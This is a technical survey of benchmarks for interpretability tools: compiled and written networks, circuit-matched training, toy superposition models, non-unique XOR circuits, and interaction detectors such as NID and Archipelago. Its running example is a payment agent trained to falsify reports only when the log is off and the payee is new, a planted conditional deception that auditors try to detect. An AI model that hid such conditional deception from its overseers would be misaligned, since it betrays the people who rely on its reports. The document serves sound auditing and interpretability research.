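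*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) compiles circuits of AND and OR into networks that match them on every possible on/off input, though its guarantee of interpretability covers modules, not individual hidden units. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) used the ALTA compiler to write a parity program, which extends XOR to many features, into a transformer that the researchers could train further. They had to replace layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers, because ALTA's weights do not work with it. Tracr's networks omit that step.

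Language models have also begun to write weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied networks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote to play Breakout. One of them used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two AI models independently translated an Astra network back into Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra's networks averaged only 50 percent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, a task for which there is no short program. Goworek and colleagues suggest that written networks could supply more varied test cases for interpretability, but say that their relevance to trained networks has not yet been established.

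Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude agents write small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks. All 26 runs with the strongest agent were 100 percent accurate on 2,000 new examples, and fresh sessions could rebuild equally accurate models from descriptions of at most 200 words. An agent also wrote a model that classifies text as positive or negative. One of its attention layers detects an earlier word such as "not" and flips the positive evidence that follows it, so the interaction between "not" and "good" is planted in a known layer.

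All these networks are small or separate from ordinary language processing. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, instead had an AI agent add attention heads and MLP neurons to two existing language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. In one task, a puzzle about who is lying, the answer is yes exactly when the word for lying occurs an even number of times. Another task was to evaluate expressions made of AND, OR and NOT. Every module the agent completed for these two tasks scored 100 percent on the final test, but two of the 20 sessions ran out of time before producing one.

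A gate holds each added part at zero unless the prompt matches its task. When Rivadeneira Quintero combined several modules in one model, its predictions on about a million tokens of unrelated text were identical to the original model's. The tester therefore gets a known mechanism inside a real language model, but one that switches off completely outside its task could be easier to isolate than one the model learned alongside everything else. The modules are also not proven correct on every input. The project's addition modules can fail on rare long runs of digit pairs that each sum to nine.

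### Training a network to match a circuit

Instead of writing the weights, a tester can train a network to carry out a program's steps in chosen places. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2022, called interchange intervention training (IIT). The tester assigns each variable in the program to part of the network, such as an attention head or an MLP block. Each training example then uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The program runs on b, except that one variable V takes the value it would have on s. The network also runs on b, with the activations assigned to V taken from its run on s. This is activation patching used as a training exercise, and the loss penalises any difference between the two results:

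L(IIT) = Σ Loss(P[b, V from s], N[b, Π(V) from s])

Here P is the program, N is the network, Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to V, and the sum is over pairs of inputs.

The method suits interactions well. Suppose the payment agent's program has one variable for the log and another for the payee. The base input has the log on and a new payee, and the source input has the log off and a known payee. The correct output for both is an honest report. Copying the source's log variable into the base gives the log off and a new payee, for which the correct output is a false report. To match that output, the network can't memorise the answer to each input and must hold the two conditions separately before combining them.

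However, IIT never swaps the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can affect the output unnoticed. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. For instance, the assigned component might compute 3x while the other two compute x + 2 and −x, so the three always sum to 3x + 2. If the source input is s, swapping the assigned component gives 3s + 2, as the program requires, because the other two still add up to 2. But if the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping only the component that computes x + 2 changes the answer from 5 to 9.

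Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps a component U that has no assigned variable and requires the output to remain the correct answer for the base, y(b):

L(strict) = Σ Loss(y(b), N[b, U from s])

A third loss trains the network to give correct answers when nothing is swapped. In their tests, networks trained without the strictness loss often had influential components outside the intended circuit, while networks trained with it had very few.

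Gupta and colleagues used this strict version to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified circuit for working out which name should complete a sentence. They accepted each of the 16 main models only if, on validation inputs, it matched the program after every swap of an assigned component and its output stayed the same after every swap of an unassigned one. The 69 models they added later score between about 99.6 and 100 percent on these two tests.

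InterpBench is not specifically a testbed for interactions. Judging by the task descriptions, at least 38 of the 59 TracrBench programs apply one fixed function to each token, such as doubling or squaring it, and at least seven of the 16 main tasks also treat each token separately. These models contain no interaction between tokens, but they could show whether a tool reports interactions that aren't there. Other models do contain interactions. For example, one multiplies each element by the length of the sequence.

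InterpBench also locates variables less precisely than Tracr does. A tester knows which head or MLP block carries a variable, but training determines which neurons and directions inside it are used. If an MLP block combines two variables, InterpBench can show that a tool found the right block, but not the right neurons.

The original strictness loss also has the payment auditor's flaw of changing only one thing at a time. If two unassigned components can back each other up, swapping either one leaves the output unchanged, and only swapping both reveals their influence. To discourage such backups, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the unassigned components together in the 69 later models, but not in the 16 main ones. In the main models, replacing unassigned components one at a time with average values rarely changed an answer. Replacing all of them at once left accuracy between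 63 and 100 percent on the 14 classification tasks, and much lower on the two tasks with numerical outputs. Gupta and colleagues note that so many replacements can push a network into unnatural states, so the drop doesn't prove that hidden backups exist, but it does make a perfect score on single swaps weaker evidence that the unassigned components have no influence.

In return, the networks look much more like normally trained ones. For one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in an MLP layer with that of a normally trained network, using a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions. Tracr's network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench-style network 0.16. Similar weights don't guarantee similar mechanisms, however, and the training also left the models with very small gradients, which may put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. Each model also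 performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a larger, pretrained language model to carry out three RASP algorithms. They could decode the programs' variables from a set of directions in the model's shared channel. This is evidence that the variables are present, but it does not show that the model uses them.

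### Training on a task that requires the rule

A tester can also leave the network's internals alone and train it on a task that can't be done perfectly without the interaction. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models to classify strings from a formal language perfectly. If a network is right on every possible input, it computes exactly the function that defines the task, so the tester can calculate every interaction between inputs from that definition. Perfect accuracy on a sample doesn't guarantee this, because the network may compute a different function on rare inputs.

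Perfect accuracy on every input doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Lžičař's main example is addition modulo p, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock with p hours. When p is 2, this is XOR. A network could store a separate answer for each of the p² pairs of numbers in a table, or apply one shared rule to all of them. Changing one stored answer need not affect the others, but changing the shared rule affects every pair. Lžičař counted the independent ways small changes to each mechanism can alter its predictions, and found p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for the rule. For p = 7, that is 294 against 6, although both mechanisms give the same answers with the same confidence. From these outputs alone, a tester could score a tool that reports interactions between the two inputs, but wouldn't know which mechanism a circuit tool should find.

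One way to recover the missing ground truth is to reverse-engineer the trained network, though the ground truth is then only as reliable as the analysis. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) does this for a small network, with the plan of using the result to test other tools. That network applies ReLU to each input separately, so its task includes superposition but no interactions.

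*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network that computes AND for many pairs of features using overlapping sets of neurons. Each answer comes from a weighted sum of many neurons. When the researchers fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the rest, they still got a similar pattern. Such a network may have no neuron dedicated to a particular AND, so a tool that looks for one would fail even though the interaction is real. Tracr cannot produce this situation because it gives every pair of values its own unit.

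### Fine-tuning a condition into a language model

Fine-tuning, or further training a trained model on chosen examples, brings the test closer to an auditor's work. A tester can take a full language model and train it to misbehave only when two conditions hold, or to follow a decision tree, as Zhong and colleagues did with their 720 models. The tester knows which behaviour the examples were chosen to teach and can check whether the model shows it on new prompts, but doesn't know how the model stores the rule.

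The model may also learn a rule other than the intended one. If the payment agent's training examples never include a known payee with the log off, then "falsify the report whenever the log is off" fits the examples as well as the intended AND rule. Both the training examples and the check afterwards therefore have to cover all four cells of the table.

Testing with only one wording can mislead in the same way. Besides using the modules that the agent wrote, Rivadeneira Quintero trained both language models on the lying puzzle with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned models scored 99.9 and 100 percent on new puzzles in the usual format, but 55.8 and 53.6 percent on reworded puzzles, where guessing would give 50. The written modules scored 100 and 99.4 percent on the same reworded puzzles. A tester who checked only the usual format would have concluded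 that fine-tuning had planted a general parity rule. High accuracy on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. The LoRA training used a limited number of examples, though, and more varied wording might have produced a more general rule.

### Adding effects to recorded answers

The last method changes the data instead of the model. A tester records a real model's scores on many inputs and adds an amount δ wherever two features are both present. This raises the second difference by exactly δ. The original scores may already contain an interaction of unknown size, so the tester knows the added amount but not the total. The tester can run the tool before and after the addition and check whether its estimate rises by δ.

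Adding δ only when both features are present also gives each feature an extra main effect, equal to δ/2 when the inputs are balanced. To leave the main effects unchanged, the tester can instead add (δ/4)s₁s₂ to every score, with each feature coded as −1 or 1. For yes-or-no answers, the tester has to add the effect to either the probability of a yes or its logit, then draw new answers.

Researchers can use planted answers to test statistical audits, such as the one that Rahul and colleagues examined, on data with realistic noise and correlations. The model contains no mechanism for the added effect, so this method can't be used to test activation patching or any other tool that examines a model's internals.

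### How the methods compare

In this table, "known" means what the tester can rely on without analysing the finished model.

| Method | What is known | Realism | Interactions it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a program with Tracr | Function, algorithm and exact location | Low: mostly zero weights, no superposition | Any function of variables with a limited set of values; matches between tokens |
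| Write a module into a language model | Algorithm and location of the added parts; function on tested inputs | Mixed: real model, but separate, gated parts | Parity, Boolean expressions, arithmetic |
| Train to match a circuit, as in InterpBench | Function and algorithm on tested inputs; location to the nearest head or MLP block | Medium: ordinary-looking weights, but small models with one task each | Those in the chosen program; many existing programs have none between tokens |
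| Train to perfection on a task | Function on tested inputs | Medium: ordinary training, usually of small models | Any rule the network can learn, including many overlapping ANDs |
| Fine-tune a conditional behaviour | Behaviour on tested prompts | High: full language model | Combinations of conditions that a prompt can express |
| Add effects to recorded answers | Size of the added effect | High for the data; no mechanism in the model | Any order and size, on a chosen scale |

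## Whether the planted mechanism is present and has one correct description

Scoring a tool against the designer's answer works only if the model contains the mechanism the designer intended and no other answer is equally correct. One toy model probably did not contain the intended mechanism, and researchers had already tested two tools on it. The second condition fails badly in small networks trained on XOR.

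### A toy model that probably lacked its mechanism

Superposition can involve computation as well as storage. A layer computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by sharing each neuron among several functions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a network that seemed to do this. It takes 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time, while the rest lie between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix writes the inputs into a shared channel of 1,000 dimensions, an MLP with 50 neurons adds its results to the channel, and the transposed matrix reads out 100 outputs. The training target for each output is

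yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The channel already carries xᵢ to the output, so the MLP's task appears to be to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. A simple solution would compute 50 of the ReLUs with one neuron each and ignore the rest. For an active input spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring the ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Because they couldn't settle the question, they called it "compressed computation".

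Braun and colleagues used the network to test attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a tool that splits a network's weights into components. APD trains the components to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the output on any one input using only a few of them, and to each be simple, meaning that their matrices have low rank. On this network, APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, though some components also carried part of a second function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the ones for the active inputs were kept, but greatly increased the error if they were not. They reported that APD had identified the ground-truth mechanisms up to a small error.

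Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, then tested a successor, SPD, on the same network. Both tools split the weights leading into the MLP into 100 parts, one per input. APD had also split the weights leading out of it into 100 parts, but SPD found effectively a single part there, active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect. They decided that APD's was wrong, partly because SPD reproduced the original computation more cleanly. That may be a good reason to prefer SPD's answer, but the network can't be an independent test of SPD if SPD's own results helped determine which answer counts as correct.

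A more basic objection came from Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The random matrix gives each input a direction in the channel, and these directions are nearly but not exactly at right angles. Writing the inputs into the channel and reading them back therefore returns a slightly mixed version, (I − M)x, where I is the identity matrix and M is a matrix of mostly small errors. To reach the target x + ReLU(x), the MLP has to supply

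ReLU(x) + Mx

The MLP can therefore reduce its error by working on Mx, which has nothing to do with the ReLUs.

Several experiments suggest that the network's advantage came from the mixing term. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it, so the term was not just helping training find a better way to compute ReLUs. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and appeared even when M was random. The neurons also read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions in which M was strongest. However, the explanation is incomplete, because weights they derived from M alone beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network. The benchmark of 0.083 also assumes targets without the mixing term, so it isn't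 an exact comparison for a network trained with the term.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the path that carries x directly to the output, which makes M zero. The network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared error. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error (the L⁴ loss), which penalises one large error more heavily than several small ones. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, which it could only do by sharing its 50 neurons among them, and its loss was about 1/28 of the simple solution's.

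Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one input's activation values onto the neurons in a second input's codeword of the same length, the network's largest output was always the one for the second input. A description that used the known codewords and only three adjustable numbers had a loss within 13 percent of the trained network's.

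Stefan Heimersheim is an author of the original study, the objection and the reply, so they don't come from three independent teams. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) separately checked the role of the loss by training 400 small networks of various widths. In networks trained on the L⁴ loss, a linear rule could be used to identify whether any given feature was on with up to four to ten features active at once, depending on the width. In networks trained on squared error, no linear rule worked for some features.

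APD split the weights into parts tied to single inputs, and the removal tests support that. But this earlier result doesn't show that APD can recover computation in superposition, because the network probably wasn't doing any. APD also didn't reveal the mistake; Bhagat and colleagues found the mixing term by rewriting the network's equations. The new network would be a fairer test of APD and SPD.

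Even the new network does not compute its training target exactly, because sharing neurons adds interactions that the target lacks. Suppose two inputs share a neuron, each with a weight of 0.34, which is typical of this network. The neuron then computes ReLU(0.34x₁ + 0.34x₂). For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, with a baseline of zero, its second difference is 0 − 0.34 − 0 + 0 = −0.34. A tool that reported this interaction would be right, but a tester who scored it against the training target would record a false alarm.

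For interactions between inputs, researchers can easily fix the problem by calculating the ground truth from the finished network's outputs instead of from the target. Checking the mechanism is harder because it requires both interventions of the kind Gupta and colleagues used to accept their models and a control like M = 0, which removes any other way for the network to get a good score.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

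Even if the intended function is certainly present, a tool might describe the mechanism differently from the designer and still pass every test that the designer's description passes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this can happen. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough that they could search it exhaustively for circuits as part of testing two common strategies.

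One strategy starts with the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tried every subset of the neurons and connections and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are short enough for the network to implement. To test a formula, they looked for neurons that carried its intermediate values and checked each placement of those values with the swaps used in interchange intervention training. A placement passed only if every swap changed the network's output exactly as the formula predicted. They tested only two formulas on this network and found 159 placements that passed, including some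 for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they try to explain the same behaviour in the same way but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By this standard, most of the explanations conflict, though some conflicts are more serious than others. For example, another network of the same size had 114,230 labelled circuits, but only four of the 56 formulas passed the swap test, in 12 placements.

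Some of the conflicts in this network are only differences in wording. For example, XOR can be written as "not both, and at least one" or as "not (both or neither)". The placements of these two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as true. Other conflicts come from redundancy. Two neurons carry the value "at least one", so either can supply it to a formula that uses it once.

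But some labellings differ in the meaning they give a neuron. In one circuit, half of the 24 labellings assign "not both" to one neuron and "neither" to a second, and the other half assign them the other way round. Both arrangements fit the activations because each neuron has different activation levels for zero, one and two inputs on, and the threshold between true and false can go on either side of the middle level. Only one of these arrangements appears among the 12 placements that passed the swap test. Swaps therefore seem to rule out some false descriptions that fit the activations, although the comparison is inexact because the labellings apply to an isolated circuit and the swaps to the whole network.

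As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid placement. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason there are so many.

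Large language models have more capacity than toy networks but also perform many more tasks, so the counts for toy networks may not apply to them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

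### When two explanations count as the same

Whether an explanation must be unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may only need to predict behaviour or help someone control it. An auditor who wants to know when the payment agent will falsify a report can use any correct formula, because they all give the same answer. But a correct formula isn't enough for an engineer who wants to remove the fault, because different placements imply different edits.

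Another reply, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out. The strictness loss used for InterpBench enforces a similar requirement during training. Méloux and colleagues are less hopeful about choosing the simplest explanation, which still left more than one candidate in their experiments. It would also be odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because it used one extra neuron.

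A third option is to treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, at a chosen level of detail. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose this definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. To test two models, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. The two models count as equivalent if a model's internal values are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model.

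Sun and Toneva tried this on six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a duplicate-finding program. A tester could therefore use the test to give a tool partial credit for finding the right kind of algorithm. However, making variants of an ordinary trained model requires knowing which components don't matter, so the test depends on circuit discovery, which may be what the tester wants to evaluate.

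Recent studies disagree about how much the differences between circuits in language models matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions from the same kind of input also produced different circuits, which suggests that the method finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

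A test that finds no difference might be too insensitive to detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues planted a difference. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall it from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed directly that copying and recall relied on different parts, and the circuit comparison detected the difference.

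Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the inputs and got a less reassuring result. He used thousands of combinations of settings from published software to extract circuits from GPT-2 small for the task of choosing the name that completes a sentence. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed little more than chance would predict. The most common finding, in 41 percent of the circuits, was that the behaviour was mainly in early layers, and the next most common, in 28 percent, was that it was in late ones. The circuits ranged from ten connections to thousands, which accounts for some of the disagreement, and Mahale studied only one model and one task. The two studies are compatible, because circuits that one method extracts from different inputs may be interchangeable even if circuits extracted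 with different settings are not. A tester therefore has to check whether the circuits are interchangeable.

The way researchers compare circuits can also determine the result. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in two versions of a transformer trained on logic proofs. The overlap (heads on both lists as a share of all heads on either) was 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke the ties by listing heads in a fixed order. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points.

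### What a scoring rule can require

Even if a planted mechanism has several correct descriptions, a tester can still ask whether a tool finds the right input features or reports that they interact. All 56 formulas for XOR give the same four outputs, so both inputs matter and the second difference is −2 whichever formula is used. Once the testbed fixes the scale, the baseline and the list of features, each question has one correct answer.

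There is one correct description of which input combinations produce which outputs, but there may be many correct descriptions of how the features interact through the model's steps and neurons. A testbed that scores descriptions of the steps should accept any that correctly predicts the result of every swap, and one that scores only descriptions of the input-output behavior should accept any formula with the right outputs.

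Interactions between internal features are less clear-cut. Suppose a tool finds that an XOR network computes two features, a ("at least one input is on") and b ("both inputs are on"). On every possible input, XOR equals both a − b, in which the features don't interact, and "a and not b", in which they do. The two expressions differ only when b is on and a is off. No input can produce that state, but swapping in a feature's value from another input can. The tester therefore has to decide whether to consider such states before scoring a tool on whether it reports an interaction between a and b.

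When the question is about mechanism, a scoring rule should treat a feature and its negation as the same. It should also accept any neuron that carries the required value and passes the same swap tests as the neuron in the answer key, and any circuit that can replace the intended one in every test condition. The rule should therefore score circuits by intervention rather than by how many components they share with the key. The one exception is when two neurons carry the same value. Either is a correct answer to where the network represents that value, but an auditor who wants to disable the mechanism needs to find both.

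## Tools that look for interactions among inputs

Interactions among inputs are the easiest kind to score because, once "interaction" is defined, the model's outputs determine which inputs interact. Tools for finding them use either the model's outputs on many chosen examples or the weights into a network's first layer. Both kinds of tool do well on small groups of inputs that interact strongly in most contexts, but badly on interactions that appear only when many conditions hold at once.

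### Reading the first layer's weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, introduced a method called Neural Interaction Detection (NID). It relies on the fact that two inputs can interact only if both feed into some common unit of the network. Otherwise the network just adds up their effects. NID looks for these meeting points in the first layer and gives each pair of inputs j and k the score

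strength(j, k) = Σᵢ zᵢ · min(|wᵢⱼ|, |wᵢₖ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to first-layer unit i, and zᵢ is an upper limit on how strongly that unit can affect the output. NID computes zᵢ by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding the products. The formula uses the smaller of the two input weights because a unit with zero weight on either input can't make them interact. For example, a unit with z = 2 and weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 on three inputs adds 1.6 to the score of the first two and 0.1 to the score of each pair that includes the third.

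The test used ten formulas with ten inputs each. For each formula, Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 data points, trained networks on a third of them and ranked all 45 pairs of inputs. They scored the ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that interacts ranks above a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the average score and the scores for four of the harder formulas.

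| Method | Average of ten | F2 | F5 | F6 | F7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| NID, plain network | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| NID, with separate networks for main effects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

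The first two methods fit simple formulas with product terms, which suit few of these functions. Additive Groves compares tree models that are allowed to use an interaction with tree models that are not. NID did better on average and ran far faster. But its scores may be slightly inflated, because Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum instead of five other kinds of average after trying all six on the same ten functions.

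Some of the low scores may not reflect flaws in the tool. F6 contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which can be approximated by a sum of three curves, one for each variable. The version of NID with separate networks for main effects learned those curves, so the planted interaction was largely missing from the part of the model that NID analyzes.

F7 shows that weak interactions are hard to detect. One of its terms is 1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²), with every input between −1 and 1. The squared product averages (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004, so the term is almost always close to 1. Yet it is the only source of nine of the 14 true pairs. A network could predict the data well without learning those nine pairs, and no method scored above 0.84 on F7.

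A tool with a high AUC can also rank many false pairs above true ones. In a larger test with 1,000 inputs and 950 true pairs, NID scored 0.984. With about 498,500 false pairs, that means an average of 1.6 percent of them, or roughly 8,000, rank above any given true pair. A few badly ranked true pairs could account for much of that average, so an auditor can't tell from the AUC alone how far down the list to read.

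NID can also search for larger groups of interacting inputs, but it often reports several linked pairs as one group. Given x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairs, it tends to report a three-way interaction. Because it uses absolute weights, it also can't detect when two units cancel. The expression ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but NID would report one. Tsang and colleagues consider an exact cancellation unlikely in a trained network, but it is quite possible in one whose weights are written directly, because this identity is a convenient way to pass a sum through a ReLU layer.

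### Long conjunctions and the choice of context

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the model's outputs. It takes an input to explain and a baseline, and computes the second difference for each pair of features just twice, once with all the other features at their input values and once with them all at their baseline values. It then squares the two results and averages them.

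The test functions had 40 features, each equal to 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. The first function was a sum of products. The others contained a main effect for every feature and ANDs that output 1 when every condition held and −1 otherwise. The table gives each method's AUC for ranking feature pairs.

| Method | Products | Two 20-part ANDs of input values | One 20-part AND of baseline values, one of input values | One 3-part AND of mixed values, one 20-part AND of input values |
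|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Two features in a 20-part AND interact only when the other 18 conditions hold. If each condition holds half the time, a random context has a 1 in 2¹⁸ (262,144) chance of meeting all 18. In every other context the second difference is zero, the same as for a pair that never interacts. Archipelago's first context always meets all 18 conditions when the AND requires the input values, and its second always does when the AND requires the baseline values.

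Only about one in a million random data points satisfies the whole AND, so a network trained on random samples would probably never encounter one that does. This is a problem for methods that learn from data, such as NID, which can't find an interaction that the network didn't learn.

The Shapley interaction index should have done better than 0.50. Its formula weights contexts unequally, and the contexts that satisfy the other 18 conditions have a total weight of 1/19. An exact calculation would therefore rank the pairs perfectly, giving every true pair at least 2/19 and every false pair zero. But calculating the index exactly by running the model on every combination of 40 features would take about a trillion runs, so the low score presumably comes from how the test estimated the index.

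The last column also can't show whether the other methods find short ANDs. A 20-part AND contains 190 pairs, while a three-part AND contains only three. A method that found all three pairs from the short AND and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of about 0.51, and guessing on every pair would give 0.5.

Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these functions for Archipelago's two contexts and that the other methods were not built for them. It is easy to construct a function on which Archipelago fails, such as an AND of six conditions, three of which match the input and three the baseline. Detecting any pair then requires a context that mixes input and baseline values. Archipelago tests no such context, so all 15 pairs score zero. Tsang and colleagues assume that such large mixed interactions are unlikely, because a baseline such as a blank word has no meaning of its own. That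 is reasonable for a film review, but less so for an agent's settings, where "log on" means as much as "log off".

### Networks trained on formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction tools on their formal-language networks. These were small LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, but transformers gave similar results.

The metric takes one symbol and ranks all the others by their interaction scores with it. It equals 1 if the symbol's true partner comes first, 0 if it comes last, and about 0.5 on average if the interaction scores are random. The final score is the average over symbols and strings.

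In the identity-rule language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, regardless of what follows. In the Dyck-2 language, a string is valid if its round and square brackets are properly nested, so each opening bracket should interact most with the bracket that closes it. Jumelet and Zuidema created invalid examples by changing one symbol of a valid string. The table shows how strongly the scores depended on what replaced an "absent" symbol.

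| Method | Identity: zeros | Identity: valid strings | Identity: invalid strings | Dyck: zeros | Dyck: other bracket type | Dyck: symbols that fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
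| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

Zero vectors did poorly in nearly every case. They don't represent any symbol the network was trained on, so the network may respond to them erratically.

Swapping each bracket for the other type worked best on Dyck-2 because it produces a large interaction between paired brackets. For a single pair, "()" and "[]" are valid while "(]" and "[)" are not, so the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, the largest possible for outputs between 0 and 1. This pattern is a negated XOR, so the two Shapley-based indices can find XOR-like interactions almost perfectly with the right baseline. But choosing that baseline requires knowing the rule, and Jumelet and Zuidema note that the equivalent for natural language is unclear. Drawing replacements that fit the rest of the string worked nearly as well and requires only the training data,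 but sampling them is hard for more complex tasks.

On the identity rule, Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each scored 1.00 with one baseline, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that they consistently fail is too strong for that rule. However, the two methods needed opposite baselines, and an auditor who didn't know the rule couldn't tell which to use.

They then turned to RoBERTa, a language model they used to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows the true interactions in this model, so they checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. Zeros, which had done badly on the artificial languages, now gave the two Shapley-based indices their best scores, about 0.74. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either results on artificial languages don't predict results on natural language, or the model relies less on grammatical dependencies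 than they expected. They call the general difficulty the attribution generalisation problem and regard it as unsolved.

### Two recent benchmarks

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of small networks with hand-set weights, each designed to show one kind of behaviour. Several of the networks contain interactions, but the benchmark tests only methods that score features one at a time.

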